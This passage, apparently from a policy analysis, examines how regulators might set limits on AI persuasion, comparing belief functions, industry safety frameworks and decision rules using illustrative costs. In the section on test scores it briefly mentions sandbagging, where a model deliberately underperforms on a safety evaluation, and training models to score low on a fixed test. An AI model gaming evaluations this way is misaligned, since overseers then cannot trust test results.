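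Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility reliably measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each equally likely, and a jailer names the second prisoner as innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know how the jailer would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 1/2, so the gap is zero even though the probability is still unknown. This is a serious problem for a proposal meant mainly to show ignorance.

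Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for turning this evidence into a basis for decisions can't use that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer called Pearl's review of the problems thorough.

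One of Pearl's observations still supports part of Lohn's case. Pearl notes that a person who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects listeners to become more confident, not less. Lohn similarly suspects that some experts say "probability" when they mean Belief. If an expert who says 25% means [0.25, 0, 0.75], then under Pearl's method the statement is evidence that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. A listener who had put the probability at 1% would raise it only to about 1.3%. A listener who took the same statement as a probability might adopt 25%.

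Asking for Belief and Plausibility doesn't make the answers accurate. Lohn accepts that they are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn mainly aims to describe and communicate risk better, and regards greater accuracy as secondary.

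### Why a triplet doesn't choose a policy

Lohn's brief offers a way to describe evidence but no rule for choosing between policies. Strat's *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (1990) says that belief function theory "lacks a formal procedure for making decisions" and that choosing requires a further assumption. Researchers have since proposed many procedures. Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that most of them combine expected utility with a rule for choosing under ignorance, and that fundamental questions about them remain open.

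In the regulator's example, a triplet of [0.005, 0.9, 0.095] for the severe scenario has a Belief of 0.5% and a Plausibility of 10%. Lohn's formula converts it to a *q* of about 0.6%. At that value, having no limit has the lowest expected cost. Dividing the ignorance equally instead gives a *q* of about 5.3%, which favours the staged limit. The choice of conversion therefore determines the policy, even though the evidence is the same.

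Lohn expects that high Plausibility could motivate more aggressive action against AI risks. But Plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against a claim, so for someone who knows nothing, the severe scenario and the claim that it will never happen both have a Plausibility of 1.

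## What each approach implies for a limit on AI persuasion

A workable limit on AI persuasion needs a quantity that testers can measure, a level that triggers action, a party that bears the burden of proof, and a condition for lifting the limit. AI companies and the European Union have so far written rules that specify only some of these.

### The rules that exist

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" would reasonably follow. The definition gives no number for either the capability or the expected harm, so an assessor can't tell whether a 1% chance of swinging an election would count. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

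A model below the level counts as acceptable without further argument. Google has to write a safety case before it widely releases a model above the level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that Google's safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the level, in case a model passes the level between tests.

Google uses two baselines in this process. It judges whether a model reaches the level by how much harm the model adds to a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether it may release the model, it also considers what other public models can do, because a release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, each release would help justify later ones.

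Google recommends protecting a manipulative model from theft at the same security level as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and at a lower level than models that could automate AI research. It argues that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society can defend itself, so expensive security isn't worth the loss of innovation. Slower harm leaves more time to react, but it is also harder to notice.

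OpenAI originally graded its models' persuasiveness on a scale from low to critical, but it dropped the category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions.

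These criteria leave out most diffuse harms. A gradual loss of trust in institutions isn't immediate, and nobody knows how to measure it. A swung election might be irremediable, but it would count as severe only if it led to deaths or economic damage on that scale. Requiring a risk to be measurable also excludes the harms that people understand least.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of capabilities OpenAI studies for possible inclusion later.

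OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as having critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised a revision the month before, but the plans it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in December 2026, has four thresholds, none of which covers persuasion. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. For weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The trigger is therefore a capability, the test is a judgement of likelihood without a number, and the burden of proof is on the developer.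 But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors ignore them. It handles political misuse separately, through its usage rules.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) addresses likelihood more directly. Providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET explains that providers must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that providers must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. They then judge likelihood and severity, and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Because providers choose the acceptable level themselves,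 two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally persuasive models.

### Working back from a tolerable harm

An assessor with a single probability distribution can start from the harm that a regulator will tolerate and calculate a limit on how persuasive a model may be. The limit should apply to the shift in opinion that remains months after a conversation.

Suppose the other four factors in the persuasion chain keep their invented ranges and are independent. Each point of lasting shift then causes about £5.8 million of expected harm. If the regulator tolerates £5 million, the limit is:

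£5 million ÷ £5.8 million per point ≈ 0.86 points

At the rate of fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, this limit corresponds to a shift of about 5.8 points immediately after a conversation. In the same experiments, random members of the public produced a shift of 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. The AI models' lasting shift of 1.9 points is more than twice the limit. If all four factors move together instead, the limit falls to about 0.18 points.

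The regulator could also limit how many people campaigns reach rather than change the model, since harm in this chain is proportional to that number. With a lasting shift of 1.9 points and independent factors, expected harm stays within £5 million if campaigns reach an average of 1.8 million people instead of 3.9 million. This would restrict large campaigns without making the model less persuasive for someone who wants to hear its best arguments.

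Under this approach, a test result above the limit triggers action, and evidence that lowers the expected harm raises the limit. For example, if a study of users' friends and families found a social spread of 0.5, the limit would rise to about 3.4 points and current models would pass. Neither side formally bears the burden of proof, because new evidence can raise or lower the estimate. In practice, whoever disagrees with the starting distribution has to find evidence against it.

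Setting the tolerable level of harm at £5 million also needs a justification. That level should depend on what people gain from the model, which a calculation of harm leaves out.

### Restrictions that tighten in stages

Robust decision making favours light restrictions at first, with stricter ones to follow if real-world signposts pass set levels. The small simulation gives two natural steps for tightening the limit. If the regulator takes nine months to react, having no limit gives the smallest total loss when harm is below about 0.3 units a month, the staged limit does between about 0.3 and 5.6 units, and the strict cap does above that. If better reporting cuts the reaction time to four months but adds 5 units of loss, the cap gives the smallest total loss only when harm is above about 11 units a month.

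Nobody can observe these units directly, so the regulator has to choose signposts to stand in for them, such as companies' own usage data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.002% of conversations included a request that broke the company's election rules.

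If that share applies to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, which is too few for a reliable trigger. If the regulator acted whenever a weekly sample contained ten or more such requests, and the true rate doubled, chance alone would keep the count below ten in almost half of the weeks. A sample of 10 million conversations would solve this problem, because doubling the rate would raise the expected count from 200 to 400. But the larger sample would still miss any campaign that used another company's model, and a count of forbidden requests doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

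A staged limit divides the burden of proof. Companies have to supply the data, and the regulator has to show that a signpost has passed its level before tightening the rules. The rules could loosen again once the signpost has stayed below that level for a fixed period. However, a low reading can mean that there are few covert campaigns or that nobody is detecting them. So before loosening the rules, the regulator could run harmless test campaigns to see whether platforms notice them.

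### Permission, restriction and a contested middle

With a set of probabilities, the regulator should impose no limit if every value of *q* is below the break-even point of about 2.3%. It should impose the staged limit if every value is above that point but below 54%, where the cap becomes the better choice. If the set includes values on both sides of either threshold, the probabilities don't settle the choice.

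We can use the persuasion chain to turn this into a rule about capability. Let the severe scenario again mean harm above £100 million, and let *q* range from its value when the four remaining factors are independent to its value when they move together.

| Lasting shift | *q* if factors are independent | *q* if factors move together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0% | 0% | Permission |
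| 1.9 points | 0.9% | 17% | Contested |
| 3.3 points | 2.9% | 23% | Restriction |

The contested zone runs from about 0.5 to 2.9 points. The three values in the table are the lower end, central estimate and upper end of the 95% interval that Hackenburg and colleagues found for current models, so the best available measurement is compatible with all three results. A larger follow-up study would narrow the interval, but if it confirmed 1.9 points, current models would stay in the contested zone until researchers learned how the factors are linked.

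These invented numbers never clearly justify the strict cap. Even if the whole 13-point shift lasted and all the other factors moved together, *q* would be about 38%, still below 54%.

In the contested zone, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the risk is too high, there is no limit until the lowest probability in the set passes 2.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state must justify restrictions favors this approach. If the company has to show that its model is safe enough, the staged limit applies until the highest probability falls below 2.3%. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case expected cost has the same effect here as placing the burden on the company.

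Belief functions allow a similar choice. A regulator can restrict a model when the Belief in severe harm exceeds a threshold, or when the Plausibility of severe harm does. With a Belief of 0.5%, a Plausibility of 10% and a threshold of 2.3%, the first rule would permit the model and the second would restrict it. The theory doesn't determine which rule to use, but it makes the burden of proof explicit.

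### A cap for the worst case

A worst-case rule sets the cap low enough that harm would stay tolerable even if every other factor were at its highest. With the invented ranges and a tolerable harm of £5 million, the cap is the 0.02 points calculated earlier.

No developer could show that a model complies with the cap. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants and a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Reducing that margin to 0.02 points would take about 15 million participants. The cap would therefore amount to a ban on using AI to persuade people about the subjects it covers. The developer bears the entire burden of proof, and only evidence that rules out the severe scenario would lift the restriction.

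A brief ban is easier to defend. If the strict cap reduces benefits evenly over the simulation's 40 months, a cap that applied only in the month before a vote would reduce them by 1.5 units instead of 60. But it would not protect against influence that had built up earlier.

### Thresholds for complex systems

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators may have to act before they have enough evidence to estimate a risk. They describe AI and the society around it as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small change can set off a large one. By the time anyone understands the effects of such a change, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

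They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve little later. On this view, the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves. A late limit on AI persuasion could fail in the same way if equally persuasive models were already in wide use.

The argument depends on how losses grow. Kolt and colleagues point out that if harm spreads exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies, while the losses from early action often just add up. In the small simulation, suppose an unrestricted model causes 0.5 units of harm in the first month. If the monthly harm stays constant, waiting until the ninth month instead of the fourth to react adds 2.5 units. If it doubles every month, the same delay adds 248. With a nine-month reaction time, the total loss under the staged limit would then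 be about 266 units, compared with 60 under the strict cap. The staged limit would lead to a smaller loss than the cap only if the regulator reacted within six months.

Nobody knows whether AI persuasion grows like this. For opinions to spread like a disease, each person who changed their mind would have to persuade more than one other person before the effect faded. This seems less likely because the effect of a single conversation fades considerably within months, but how often people who are persuaded go on to persuade others has not been measured. The number of campaigns using AI could also grow quickly for a while, even if each one had only a small effect.

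Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators act on interim results, such as those from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They don't propose a numerical threshold. They also want regulators to consider how closely AI systems are connected to other systems and whether damage could spread between them. One option they discuss is a version of the precautionary principle under which developers often have to prove safety first. For persuasion, early evidence that opinions spread between friends could be enough to trigger a limit before anyone had estimated *q*.

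They also see advantages in standards that don't specify in advance what information will trigger action. Such standards let a regulator respond to a danger that no signpost covers. But a company can't tell beforehand what would lead the regulator to impose or lift a restriction, and a regulator under political pressure can more easily find a reason to act or to do nothing.

### How the verdicts compare

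The table shows what each rule selects in the regulator's example, with the original costs.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, *q* = 1% | No limit |
| Lowest expected cost, *q* = 5% or 20% | Staged limit |
| Lowest expected cost, *q* = 60% | Strict cap |
| Equal weight on each scenario | Staged limit |
| More good than harm even if the risk is negligible | No limit |
| Minimax regret | Staged limit, or strict cap if a total ban is added |
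| Minimax cost | Strict cap |
| Info-gap, costs within 50 | Staged limit |
| Sunstein's comparison of worst cases and sacrifices | Staged limit |
| *q* from 0.5% to 10%, E-admissibility | No limit or staged limit |
| *q* from 0.5% to 10%, smallest worst expected cost | Staged limit |
| *q* of 10%, average of the worst tenth of outcomes | Strict cap |
| Belief 0.5%, Plausibility 10%, Lohn's conversion | No limit |
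| Belief 0.5%, Plausibility 10%, ignorance divided equally | Staged limit |

The staged limit ranks first under most rules because it is only 10 units worse than no limit if effects fade, but 300 units better if they spread and persist. No limit ranks first under rules where the severe scenario has a probability below about 2.3% or is excluded. The cap ranks first when the severe scenario is more likely than not, or when the rule is based on little besides the worst outcomes.

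The number of rows that favor the staged limit doesn't show that it is the right policy, because several of the rules are similar and all of them use the same invented costs. The most important assumption is that the staged limit costs only 100 in the severe scenario, which requires the regulator to notice the harm and act in time. If the regulator reacts more slowly and the other costs stay the same, the staged limit has the lowest expected cost over a narrower range of probabilities.

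| Cost of the staged limit in the severe scenario | Months to react, at 10 units of harm a month | Staged limit is best when *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 2.3% to 54% |
| 200 | 19 | 3.3% to 26% |
| 300 | 29 | 6.4% to 17% |
| 360 | 35 | Never |

If the staged limit costs 360, the best choice is no limit when *q* is below 14% and the cap when *q* is above 14%. Under minimax regret, the choice switches to the cap once the staged limit costs more than 120. A regulator that can't get data from companies and platforms therefore has much less reason to prefer a staged limit, whichever of these rules it follows.

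### What a limit takes away

The invented costs also include the benefits that people lose under each policy, and changing these can reverse the result. If the strict cap cost 20 units instead of 60, it would have the lowest expected cost whenever *q* was above 10%. If it cost more than 83, it would never have the lowest expected cost, and if it cost more than 100, even minimax cost would select the staged limit. If the staged limit's monitoring and early restrictions cost 30 units instead of 10 when effects fade, having no limit would be better up to a *q* of about 7%.

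These benefits are as real as the harms, and there is direct evidence of them for charity. In the experiment with Save the Children, the AI increased donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. A small charity that can't afford fundraisers would lose more from a cap than a large one that employs them. Similarly, a cap on political persuasion would hurt poorer campaigns more, because a rich campaign can replace the model with paid canvassers.

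Limits based on capability are also poorly targeted. A model's persuasiveness seems to depend mostly on how many factual claims it makes, true or false, so a company could meet a cap by making its model less informative without making it more honest. People who use the model to understand a policy would then learn less.

Restricting uses avoids some of this drawback. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, for example, still allow charity appeals and private questions about policy. But such rules can also stop an honest candidate with little money from using AI, while a covert campaign will try to hide its purpose. A ban on undisclosed AI accounts, or a limit on how many people a campaign may contact with AI, would target covert campaigns more closely. Both are harder to enforce than a test before release.

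### Whether a test score can trigger a limit

Testers can measure how far a model shifts opinions in a few weeks and compare its score with those of other models and people. This makes the score attractive as a trigger for a limit, but its connection to harm is weak.

The same model can produce very different scores. In the experiment on basic income, the open conversation scored 21 or about 12 points depending on the scale, and covert argument scored about 1. A legal limit of 15 points would therefore permit or restrict the same chatbot depending on the scale and how the chatbot was used. A law could fix the subject, the scale, the length of the conversation and the instructions to the model, but companies could then train their models to score low on that test. OpenAI already studies "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a safety evaluation than it would in real conditions.

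A persuasion score also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good argument. Google DeepMind's model was not significantly more persuasive when told to manipulate people. Google's critical level concerns manipulation, so a test for it would have to examine how a model persuades as well as how much.

Sampling error adds to the problem, because comparisons between the AI and human debaters had a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A test of that size couldn't reliably distinguish a model at 12 points from one at 13. A threshold at the level of human professionals would also no longer distinguish between the leading models, because the ones tested already exceed it.

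The score is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to restrict. OpenAI does something similar for the risks it tracks. When an automated test result exceeds an "indicative threshold", the company may run slower and more expensive studies before deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level. For persuasion, a regulator could require a company whose model scores high to run a follow-up after several months, survey users' friends and report on campaigns that use the model. The regulator would then base any restriction on those results. Because a mistaken score would lead to an unnecessary study rather than the loss of a product, the regulator could set a low threshold for requiring one.

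However, a low score should not exempt a company from reporting. Harm depends on how many people a model reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them, and millions of people might use a weakly persuasive model every day.
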